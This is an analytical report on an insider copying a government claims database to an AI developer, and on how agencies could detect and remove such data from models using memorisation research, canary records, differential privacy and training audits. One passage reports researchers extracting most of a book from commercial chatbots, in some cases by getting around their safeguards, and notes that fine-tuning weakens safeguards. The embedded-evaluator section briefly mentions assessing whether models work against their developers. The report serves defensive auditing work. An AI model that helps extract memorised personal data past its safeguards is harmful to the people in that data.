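Most of these methods are good at catching snooping employees but poor at catching the hypothetical engineer. Her job requires her to open every record, so any alert based on volume would go off daily, and reviewers would soon ignore it. If Estonian-style notices went to all 50 million claimants, each would see the same accurate line about a system migration. The agency would do better to ignore what she reads and flag any copy sent somewhere other than the new server, which should produce very few alerts.

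An AI model could also read all 10,000 alerts much more cheaply than 100 people could, so reviewing every alert is probably more practical than it was a few years ago. The agency should not buy that model from the engineer's company, because the company's product would then be used to judge the conduct of its own employee. If the model ran on the company's computers, the log would also pass through them.

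### The Littlejohn leak

Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor employed by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, stole President Trump's tax information in November 2018 and gave it to The New York Times. In the summer of 2020 he took the tax records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans and gave them to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation.

The Times published its articles in September 2020, nearly two years after the first theft, and ProPublica began publishing in June 2021. There is no public evidence that the IRS noticed either theft before the articles appeared. Prosecutors charged Littlejohn in September 2023, he pleaded guilty the next month, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum for the offence. The IRS eventually put the number of affected taxpayers at about 406,000, many of them businesses.

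His employer faced no serious consequence until January 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cancelled all 31 of the department's contracts with Booz Allen. The contracts were worth $4.8 million a year, a small part of the company's annual revenue of around $12 billion, but its share price fell sharply on the news. Booz Allen condemned what Littlejohn had done and said that it kept no taxpayer data on its own systems and could not monitor activity on government networks.

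That defence is probably accurate, and it would work equally well for an AI developer whose engineer was on loan to an agency. It makes little sense to give the developer a copy of the log for its own staff, since the company could profit from the theft and the log would show it what its engineer could reach and which copies the agency had noticed, so the agency has to read the log itself. Sharing the log might make sense when the employer is a consulting firm with a reputation to protect.

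The IRS has tried to tighten its controls since the leak, with mixed results. *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), a report by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, concerns weaknesses in one of the agency's main data platforms. TIGTA also looked at 52 employees who had been allowed to use their own devices for work and who left between February and July 2025. MeriTalk reported that the IRS had not removed this access for 23 of them. The IRS removed it within a day of TIGTA's warning in October 2025 and showed evidence that none of the 23 had used the network after leaving.

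Littlejohn wanted the public to see what he took, and news articles revealed the theft. A developer that received claims records would keep quiet about them, so investigators would have only the agency's log and any traces the records left in the finished model.

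## What a trained model keeps of the records it was trained on

How much of a claims file stays in a model's weights depends on how the developer trained on it. If the file was a tiny part of a huge training set, usually hardly any of it would remain. If the developer fine-tuned a model on the file alone, the weights might store many records well enough for someone to extract them.

### How a record changes the weights

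Suppose one line of the invented agency's database gives a claimant's name followed by her social security number. The training software splits the line into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Some models treat each digit as a separate token. When the model predicts the first digit of the number, nothing earlier in the line indicates which digit it is, so the model gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%. The correct digit is 4. The software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made 4 more likely, and moves each weight a tiny step in that direction. It does the same for the other eight digits.

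That step helps the model predict only this claimant's line. The next line has a different digit after a different name, and its step may partly undo the first. But patterns shared by millions of lines, such as the order of the columns or a rise in payments every January, push the weights the same way. Over a long training run, the model learns these patterns well, while most details of any single line fade.

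Repetition can keep a detail from fading, because each repeat pushes the weights in the same direction. A detail may also last if it is so unusual that no shared pattern helps predict it. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on web text, mostly in English, with duplicates removed. The models generally memorized the texts with the rarest words best. One model could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from a single token.

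Extraction means getting a model to reproduce data that it has memorised. Successful extraction is strong evidence of memorisation if the text is too long to match by chance, and researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise data that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attempt is little evidence that the model hasn't memorised the data.

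### Names and numbers compared with prose

A social security number is short, but it is much harder to guess than prose. A fluent model can produce a common five-word phrase from a book it was never trained on, whereas a guess at nine random digits, which carry about 30 bits of information, succeeds once in a billion tries. What a model has learned about English helps it predict the wording of a letter to a claimant, but not her social security number, which it can produce reliably only if its weights store it.

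Structured files also repeat personal details in a way that letters do not. A claimant paid monthly for four years has 48 payment rows, all with the same name and number. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, but these rows have different dates and perhaps different amounts, so a simple check for duplicates would leave them in.

There is much less research on tables than on prose. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) describes memorisation in large models built for tables as largely unexplored. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular public tables word for word, but those tables probably appear on many websites, unlike a confidential claims file. *Tab-MIA* (2025) fine-tuned open models on tables. After very little training, some of its tests for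 telling training tables from other tables scored above 95%, where 50% is guessing. Putting the tables in a wordier format such as HTML made the tests less successful, so how a developer converts a database into text may affect how much of it others can detect.

### Fine-tuning on a small file

The most direct evidence on repetition comes from Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, each with roughly one to two billion parameters (individual weights), on about 83,000 examples. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in these examples, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number.

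The models almost never produced a value that had appeared only once in training. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B produced 16% of the values that had appeared five times, 64% at ten times and 95% at twenty. Google's Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero up to ten times and reached 62% at fifty. Each level of repetition used different values, so the researchers also trained one model on the same 50 values at each level. It produced none of them when they appeared once and 98% when they appeared fifty times, which shows that repetition caused the difference.

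The claimant's 48 payment rows would fall within the range where all four models revealed many values. That comparison is rough, because the experiment did not include large models or payment tables.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to train models to write follow-up plans, a task that did not require people's names. They then tested whether the models could complete a name when given the text before it and its first letter. Llama 3.2 1B did so correctly 91 times after fine-tuning, compared with 25 before. It got only 15 different names right each time, and the 25 correct completions before fine-tuning were presumably guesses at common names.

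In these summaries, repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output a name. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made the training steps about ten times larger. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. An agency therefore could not identify the claimants at risk just by counting how often each one appeared. Noor and colleagues also found that more sophisticated scores were good at showing that a model had trained on a value but poor at predicting whether the model would reproduce it.

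A developer could remove the names first, as the former DOGE engineer allegedly planned to do. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that this reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but may not eliminate it.

### A place in a huge training mix

Personal details that appear once or twice in a very large web dataset are much harder to recover. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters, all trained on a public dataset whose contents the researchers could check. They collected email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages and gave the models the 100 tokens before each one. The models correctly completed 0.03% to 0.23% of the phone numbers and 0.23% to 1.08% of the email addresses.

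Even these low rates overstate what the weights had stored. Many of the correct phone numbers followed text that gave most of the digits, such as a fax number that differed only at the end. Email addresses often contain a person's name, so a model can guess them. When the researchers left out examples with these clues, the rates fell to nearly zero. But the models are small by current standards, and the largest recovered the most, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

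Famous books are a very different case, because copies and quotations from them appear all over the internet. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave the chatbot only the opening words of each book, then repeatedly asked it to continue, and counted nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

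| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

Most other attempts recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between chatbots, so the table does not rank them by risk, and their developers have since released newer models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that a safeguard worked but not whether the rest of the book is in the weights. Likewise, an agency that asks a chatbot for a claimant's number and gets a refusal learns very little about whether the number is in the weights.

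Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards and bring out text it memorised earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues convincingly that this figure is invalid, because it counts matches as short as five words and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. But Cooper accepts that some matches ran to hundreds of words and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text.

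A model's average rate of memorisation can hide near-complete memorisation of particular texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised on average only about 0.6% of passages across a large collection of books, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It had memorised less than 1% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. For books published after the models' training had ended, the tests recovered only widely copied text, such as copyright notices and famous quotations, so chance does not explain the results.

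A general-purpose model would memorise little of most claimants' records, just as it would memorise less of a lesser-known novel such as *Sandman Slim* than of Harry Potter. But a developer could truthfully report that its model had memorised almost none of the claims file on average, even if it had stored a few people's records completely. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) reports on models trained from scratch on text with repeated book excerpts. In models that had learned to fill gaps in text, word-for-word recovery rose roughly in line with the number of repeats. The people most at risk may therefore be those whose details an agency has copied into the most tables.

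### Patient histories

Some models, such as Foresight in England, train on sequences of medical codes instead of text. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) examined one trained on hospital records without names. The researchers gave the model part of a patient's record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis (infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness), and checked whether it still predicted that diagnosis.

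Given only basic details such as age, the model flagged no one. Given the first ten codes of each record, it flagged eight people for mental illness, and given the first 50 it flagged 202, of whom about 72% had such a diagnosis. An outsider would usually need a good part of a patient's file already to learn anything this way, though an insurer or a former employee might have that.

A correct prediction does not prove that the model memorised a record. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, and a doctor might also have suspected HIV. In another, the record showed little more than a brief emergency department visit by a 48-year-old with a history of falls, yet the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories it generated. This second prediction looks more like the result of memorisation or a crude stereotype.

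To tell whether the model had memorized a patient's record or learned general patterns, the researchers changed identifying details such as the patient's age and ran the model again. If the prediction disappeared after a small change, the model had probably stored something about that person. In the two cases they illustrate, the predictions held for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned general patterns. Patients with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data are harder to protect, because the diagnosis itself can identify them.

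If a model guesses correctly about a patient's drinking, it may make little difference to her whether the guess came from her own file or from what the model learned about thousands of similar people.

### Could a model hold the whole file?

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can store by training it on random sequences. These have no patterns to learn, so if the model predicts one better than chance, it must have stored information about it. Each sequence contained 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which comes to 704 bits. The models stored small sets completely. As the researchers added more sequences, the total stored rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

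Suppose a file like the Numident holds 500 million records of 100 bytes each. A byte is eight bits, so the sum is:

500,000,000 × 100 × 8 = 4 × 10¹¹ bits

4 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ parameters

The file would fill a model of about 110 billion parameters, and some published models are several times larger. Therefore, capacity alone does not rule out storing a national register in a model's weights.

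The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier research, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 on a different task. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the file would need roughly 510 billion parameters. But real records contain common surnames and plausible birth dates, so a model would need fewer bits to store them than their raw size suggests.

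The amount of other training data matters much more than these differences. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per training token. An equal share for a 100-byte record, if it takes up 50 tokens, is about a tenth of a bit, but the social security number alone needs 30 bits. Models do not divide their capacity equally, as the Harry Potter results show, but a record that appears once is unlikely to get 300 times its equal share.

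A model can keep more of a file during fine-tuning because the file competes with far less other data. Developers often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the main model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters on small models could store about 2 bits of random data per parameter, and treats this as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with 16 million parameters could hold all 2,000 difficult claims that a supplier might keep for testing, which would come to four megabytes at two kilobytes each. The full database of 50 million claims would need 400 billion parameters, so an adapter trained on all of it would have to learn mostly general patterns. Some of the paper's adapters did the same when given too much data in a short run, learning its overall statistics without storing a single sequence, by the paper's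 measure.

A model is most likely to memorise claimants' records if a developer fine-tunes it on a modest number of them, for example to build a product for one kind of disability claim.

### Differential privacy

Developers can limit memorisation during training with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model would have turned out almost the same without any one record. Because the method adds randomness, training twice on the same data gives different models, and the guarantee concerns how likely each result is. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one record is missing from one of them. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

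P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the chance of any training result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 2 means one record can multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.4. If, without a claimant's record in the data, there was a 1% chance of getting a model that revealed her diagnosis, that chance could rise to at most 7.4% with it. Someone who was 50% sure that her record was in the data could become at most 88% sure by studying the model. An ε of 2 therefore gives limited protection, and a smaller ε gives more.

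To limit what a model keeps of any one record, the training software calculates separately how each record would change the weights. It scales down any change that exceeds a fixed limit, so an unusual record cannot affect the weights much more than an ordinary one. It then adds up the changes from a large batch of records and adds random noise in proportion to the limit before updating the weights. The noise helps to hide the effect of a single record, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of records share. Software also tracks the total privacy loss over the whole run, since every pass over a record reveals a little more about it.

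*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee was ε = 2 with a δ of about one in nine billion, and training used batches of about 518,000 sequences. The researchers gave the model the openings of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, but they detected some in every other Gemma model they compared.

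The privacy protection greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On a test of trivia questions it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. The low trivia score makes sense because the training software treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If a claimant's details are spread over five sequences, the limit for her is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is so high that it gives her little protection. An agency would need a guarantee covering all of one person's data in the file, which requires more noise or a cap on how many rows each person contributes.

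Training a model with differential privacy does not protect data that a developer adds later by ordinary fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, it reproduced 46% of the values that had appeared 50 times. When they fine-tuned all four models with differential privacy at ε = 5, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, though stronger attacks might have recovered something. The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%, Gemma 2 fell from 87% to 74% and Llama from 79% to 47%.

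The results on hospital summaries were more mixed. Differential privacy reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the most of any method Szep and colleagues tried there, but training was unstable and results varied considerably between runs.

### What the developer still gains

Differential privacy protects the person in a record, but it is meant to leave statistical knowledge in the model, which a developer can sell. Suppose an agency has records on 100,000 people with a certain back injury, of whom 62,000 returned to work within a year. For a single count like this, adding enough noise for ε = 2 would typically change the total by one person or less. The developer still learns that the rate is 62% and can use it to price disability insurance, but nobody could use the published figure to work out whether a particular claimant went back to work.

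A model that combines hundreds of such patterns would lose more accuracy. The loss usually shrinks as the number of records grows, though, and few organisations have as many records as a national government. A woman with the same injury might pay more for insurance because of the product, even if she had never made a claim. Under differential privacy, this does not count as a loss of her privacy, because it would have happened without her record.

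Differential privacy is useful when the purpose is legitimate. If the agency trained its own model to find payment errors and wanted to share it with other agencies, the method would give it a good answer to claimants who feared that the model might reveal their medical notes. It might also help projects like Foresight release their models.

However, differential privacy does nothing about the conflict of interest when a developer has taken the records. The engineer has still disclosed the files, and the company has still profited from them. Its lawyers could cite the low ε as evidence that nobody was harmed. The noise would also make it harder to prove from the finished model that the company had used the records.

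## Testing whether a database was used in training

Suppose the invented benefits agency suspects that a developer has trained a model on its 50 million claims, and the developer denies it. An inspector working for the agency has the claims and can use the model, but cannot see the developer's training data. The usual test is membership inference, which relies on models predicting text from their training data slightly better than similar text from elsewhere. The inspector compares the model's error on a claimant's record with the error expected if the developer had never used that record. The difference is usually too small and uncertain to support an accusation, unless the agency prepared for the test before anyone copied the records.

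### How well membership inference works

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested models that sort records into categories, using datasets that included hospital discharge records. They found that an outsider could sometimes tell whether a given record was in the training data.

To judge a model's error on a record, the inspector needs to know what the error would have been if the model had not been trained on that record. The most accurate tests estimate this by training many similar "reference models", some with the record and some without, and checking which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to one billion parameters each,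 on web text and used 128 of them for each test.

The measure of success was how often the test gave a higher score to a random training example than to a random unused one, where guessing would achieve 50%. When the models saw each example once, as is common in large training runs, the best result was 70%, and the result for the largest model was 55%. Repetition helped, as the test reached 74% on a model that went through half as much data twice and 62% on one that saw all of it once.

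Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 examples that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Only 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. An agency that made accusations on this basis would be wrong in more than a quarter of even its strongest cases. It would also need to train 128 models comparable to the suspect one, which is unaffordable for a frontier model.

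The test can still detect use that an inspector would miss if they only asked the model to repeat a record. The researchers could not realistically extract any of the 713 examples, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports similar results from a controlled study of OLMo 2, a larger, openly published language model. For most documents, the error rate at any useful threshold was too high to support an individual accusation. But works that appeared four to eight times in the training data were testable, and 89% of the effect remained after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The invented claimant with 48 payment rows might therefore be easier to test for than most people, although her rows are similar rather than identical.

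### Why a high score is not proof

Combining weak signals from 50 million records can give an inspector strong evidence if the errors are random, but not if something other than training on those records makes the model good at predicting benefit claims. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an outsider cannot rule this out. To convince a judge, the inspector has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a developer that had not used the data. That requires knowing how the model would have scored if the developer had trained it without the claims. The inspector does not know what else the developer trained on, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway.

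Inspectors could compare how well the model predicts the suspect records with how well it predicts claims filed after the developer finished collecting data, which cannot have been in the training set. But newer claims mention new benefit rates and drugs, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. They could use only claims filed just before and just after the cut-off date, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves few records to test. The developer may also have gathered its data months before the date it announced.

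Another test compares the probability a model assigns to the real text with the probability it assigns to a plausible alternative. Zhang and colleagues imagine a Harry Potter book whose hero has the equally ordinary name Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the real book would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many websites discuss him. This problem is smaller for confidential claims, which few websites discuss. But data breaches have put some claimants' names, addresses and social security numbers on the internet, and a developer could say that its model learned them there.

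Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the test also often flagged records that only resembled the training records. They describe a scenario in which an auditor accuses a company before a judge, and the company discredits the auditor by showing how badly the test does on such records. Claims for the same injury on the same form would be very similar, so a developer that had lawfully bought another insurer's claims could produce the same test result as one that had taken the agency's.

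Some researchers have replied by trying to control the errors. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a method that scientists use to limit false discoveries, and applies it to picking out a set of suspected training records. This suits an agency that wants to show that a developer used many of its claims and does not need certainty about any one of them. But limiting the errors depends on knowing how the model responds to records it was not trained on, which brings back the problem of finding a fair comparison. For a database that nobody prepared in advance, Zhang and colleagues' argument seems right.

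### Why random planting works

An agency can create a fair comparison by planting canary records. Suppose it adds 20 of these invented claimants to the claims database, each with a three-digit office code drawn at random by computer from the 1,000 possibilities. Later the inspector gives the suspect model each record up to the code and ranks all 1,000 codes by the probability the model assigns them. A record is a hit if its true code ranks in the top ten.

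If a model never trained on the records, the chance of a hit is 1%. This is true however the model behaves, because only ten codes can be in its top ten and the agency drew the true code without regard to the model. In general, the chance of a false hit is at most k/N, where k is the number of top places that count and N is the number of possible values. The inspector does not need to know anything about the company's training data or methods.

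Because the agency drew the codes separately, the chance of at least three hits by luck is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no hits, one hit and two hits, and 190 is the number of ways to choose two records from 20.

| Hits among 20 canaries | Chance if the developer never used the records |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% |
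| At least 2 | 1.7% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% |
| At least 4 | 0.004% |

One hit is therefore unremarkable, while three would be strong evidence. The agency has to fix the threshold before testing and should count how many models it tests. If it tested 50 models that were not trained on the database, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one got three hits.

The agency must also be able to prove that it did not choose the codes after seeing the model's answers. It can do this by depositing a fingerprint of the list of codes with a court when it plants the records. If the company hosts the model, the agency can use each set of planted records only once, because the company will see the test questions and could filter out those records in future.

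Three hits would show that the canaries reached the training data, but not how. A contractor might have leaked the database onto a website that the developer's software later copied. If the agency put different canaries in the copies it gave to the engineer, the hosting company and other agencies, the hits would point to one copy.

The agency could also use real records for the test. During the migration, its permanent staff could move a random 1% of its claims, or 500,000, so that the engineer never had access to them. If a developer later trained a model on a copy she had made, the model should predict the other claims slightly better than these. With groups this large, chance alone would produce almost no difference. But scoring real claims on a hosted model means sending them to the company under suspicion, so the inspector would need to run the model somewhere the developer could not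 see the inputs.

### No hits prove little

A developer could train on the whole database without the canary test detecting it. Noor and colleagues' fine-tuned models almost never reproduced a value that had appeared only once. Ranking the possible codes is more sensitive than asking the model for the right one, but the effect could still be small.

Suppose training raised each true code's chance of reaching the top ten from 1% to 5%. With 20 canaries, the test would get three or more hits only about 8% of the time. With 200, the agency could set the threshold at eight hits, keep the false-alarm rate at one in a thousand, and detect the database's use in training about 79% of the time. More canaries are therefore worth having if the agency can manage them safely.

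The developer could also avoid detection by dropping the office-code column, training with differential privacy, or using the claims only to test its models. Many hosted chatbots do not show the probability of every possible answer, so the inspector may have to use a cruder test or get a court to order access.

### The cost of false records

Twenty canaries among 50 million records would hardly affect the agency's statistics, but false records could do harm in a live benefits system. An invented claimant with an active claim might receive payments, and a dishonest employee who knew which claims were fake could redirect the money. If an invented claimant's social security number belonged to a real person, a matching programme could attach the false claim to that person's tax or immigration file. The false claim might be hard to remove and could stop the person's benefits.

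The agency could exclude the canaries from payment, but an engineer rebuilding the payment software would see the exclusion list. It seems safer to make each canary an old claim the agency supposedly refused and closed, under a number it has never issued and never will. These claims would not trigger payments, and few caseworkers would have a reason to open them. A small group outside the technology department could hold the list of canaries. Agencies also need to keep canaries out of data exchanges with other public bodies. This takes some care because the exchanges often run automatically.

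Zhang and colleagues suggest watermarking as another sound method. Software slightly favours certain words when it writes a text, and a model trained on enough of that text will favour them too. An agency could not watermark payment records this way without corrupting them. The method might help it check whether a supplier trained on letters drafted by an AI assistant, provided the agency controls the watermarking software.

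### Records inside the developer

The most direct evidence of what a developer trained on is in its own files, including provenance records and logs of which data went into which training run. An agency could also ask a named executive to sign a statement that the company used no state records. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, which gives the signer a reason to check. However, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers' published descriptions of their training data tended to be general and impossible to verify.

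Several researchers have proposed ways to check a developer's account of its training against the model. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) suggests that the developer combine a record of its data and training steps into a hash tree, like the one that can protect an audit log, and sign the root. An inspector could later ask for parts of the record and re-run those steps. If the developer had altered the list of data, the re-run would not produce the recorded weights.

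*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar check for a public body that wants to know whether a company trained on anything besides the data it supplied. The company hands over encrypted checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and a list of the data used between them. Re-running all the training would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would probably check a sample. If a run had 1,000 stages and the developer used undisclosed data in ten of them, re-running 50 stages at random would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those ten.

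Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any method a developer can use to convince an outsider of what data a model was trained on. In one of their methods, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the starting number from which software generates the random choices in training, which makes it harder to invent a false training history afterwards. Another uses the fact that a model is briefly much better at predicting data it has just trained on. If a developer listed web pages in place of the claims, the next checkpoint would not show the expected improvement on those pages. Their methods caught every known attack on an earlier kind of proof, as well as other attempts to cheat.

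An agency with access to the checkpoints could look for the same brief improvement on a sample of its own claims. This would be far more sensitive than testing the finished model, where the effect has had time to fade, and would take much less computation than repeating the training.

These proofs cover only the training runs that a developer discloses. A developer could train a separate insurance product on the claims without disclosing it. Even an accurate log could leave out the source, because a developer could generate new claims from the real ones and correctly list them as synthetic data. Companies may also refuse to hand over checkpoints, since a competitor could learn a great deal from them.

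### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator with access to the training data could check it directly instead of inferring its contents from the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in set categories, including customer data and model design details, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*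 (Сизов, 2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI said these organisations could receive internal material, including training data, depending on what each assessment needed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Evaluator | What it assesses | Access to training material | Asked to check where the data came from? |
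|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Not in the published terms |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Relevant training data | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and its monitoring | Records of what the model did in that run | No |
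| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of tests for problems such as deception | Transcripts from selected runs | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not specified | No |

Some of these evaluators may see training data, but they examine what a model learns from it, and the published terms do not include establishing whether the developer had a right to it. The closest was a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes", but only for their alignment, meaning whether they produce models that behave as intended. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

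An evaluator might still find a folder of benefit claims, but the terms of access could make it hard to say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can report a refusal to confirm. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At Anthropic, METR was free to disclose that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it did so.

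In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the narrow access OpenAI gave assessors, saying that none could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such assessments yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they could ask to speak to more staff. In testing whether a database was used in training, an engineer who knew where a dataset came from would be useful to interview.

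Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Gyges argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic to be an effective check, citing METR's statement that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts, and Transluce takes no payment for the pilot.

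Neither arrangement covers xAI, the developer at the centre of the questions about DOGE, but either could include checks for state data with little extra effort. An agency could give an embedded evaluator the text of its canary records, and the evaluator could search the company's stored training data for them. One exact match would be stronger evidence than any test on the finished model. The search would find nothing if the developer had deleted the files, but the evaluator could still ask why its provenance records had a gap.

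## Removing the data from a trained model

If an evaluator finds the invented agency's 50 million claims in a developer's files, the developer can delete the files within minutes, but this doesn't change its models. Whether it can also remove the claims from the weights depends on when they were used in training and whether it kept them separate from its other data. Retraining without the claims works but is expensive. Cheaper methods mostly make the records harder to retrieve and leave traces in the weights.

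### Retraining without the records

Retraining means repeating the training run without the claims and discarding the old model. Researchers call this exact unlearning, because the new weights cannot hold anything from data that the run never used. The developer has to know which files came from the agency, so poor provenance records could leave some claims in the training data.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies the economics of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments and other research, most of which a developer would not need to repeat to retrain a model without the data. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's data up to July 2026, put the most expensive single run at hundreds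 of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

Half a billion dollars is therefore a reasonable round figure for retraining a frontier model, and the largest developers could pay it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $500 million is less than five days of its spending. The delay would probably hurt more than the expense, because the run would occupy chips that the developer wanted for its next model, and the developer would have to rebuild every product based on the old one.

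If the developer used the claims only for fine-tuning, removing them is much easier, because it can delete the fine-tuned copy and go back to the base model, which never processed them. Fine-tuning on a small file is also the training most likely to make a model memorise records, so the worst case for claimants is often the easiest to undo.

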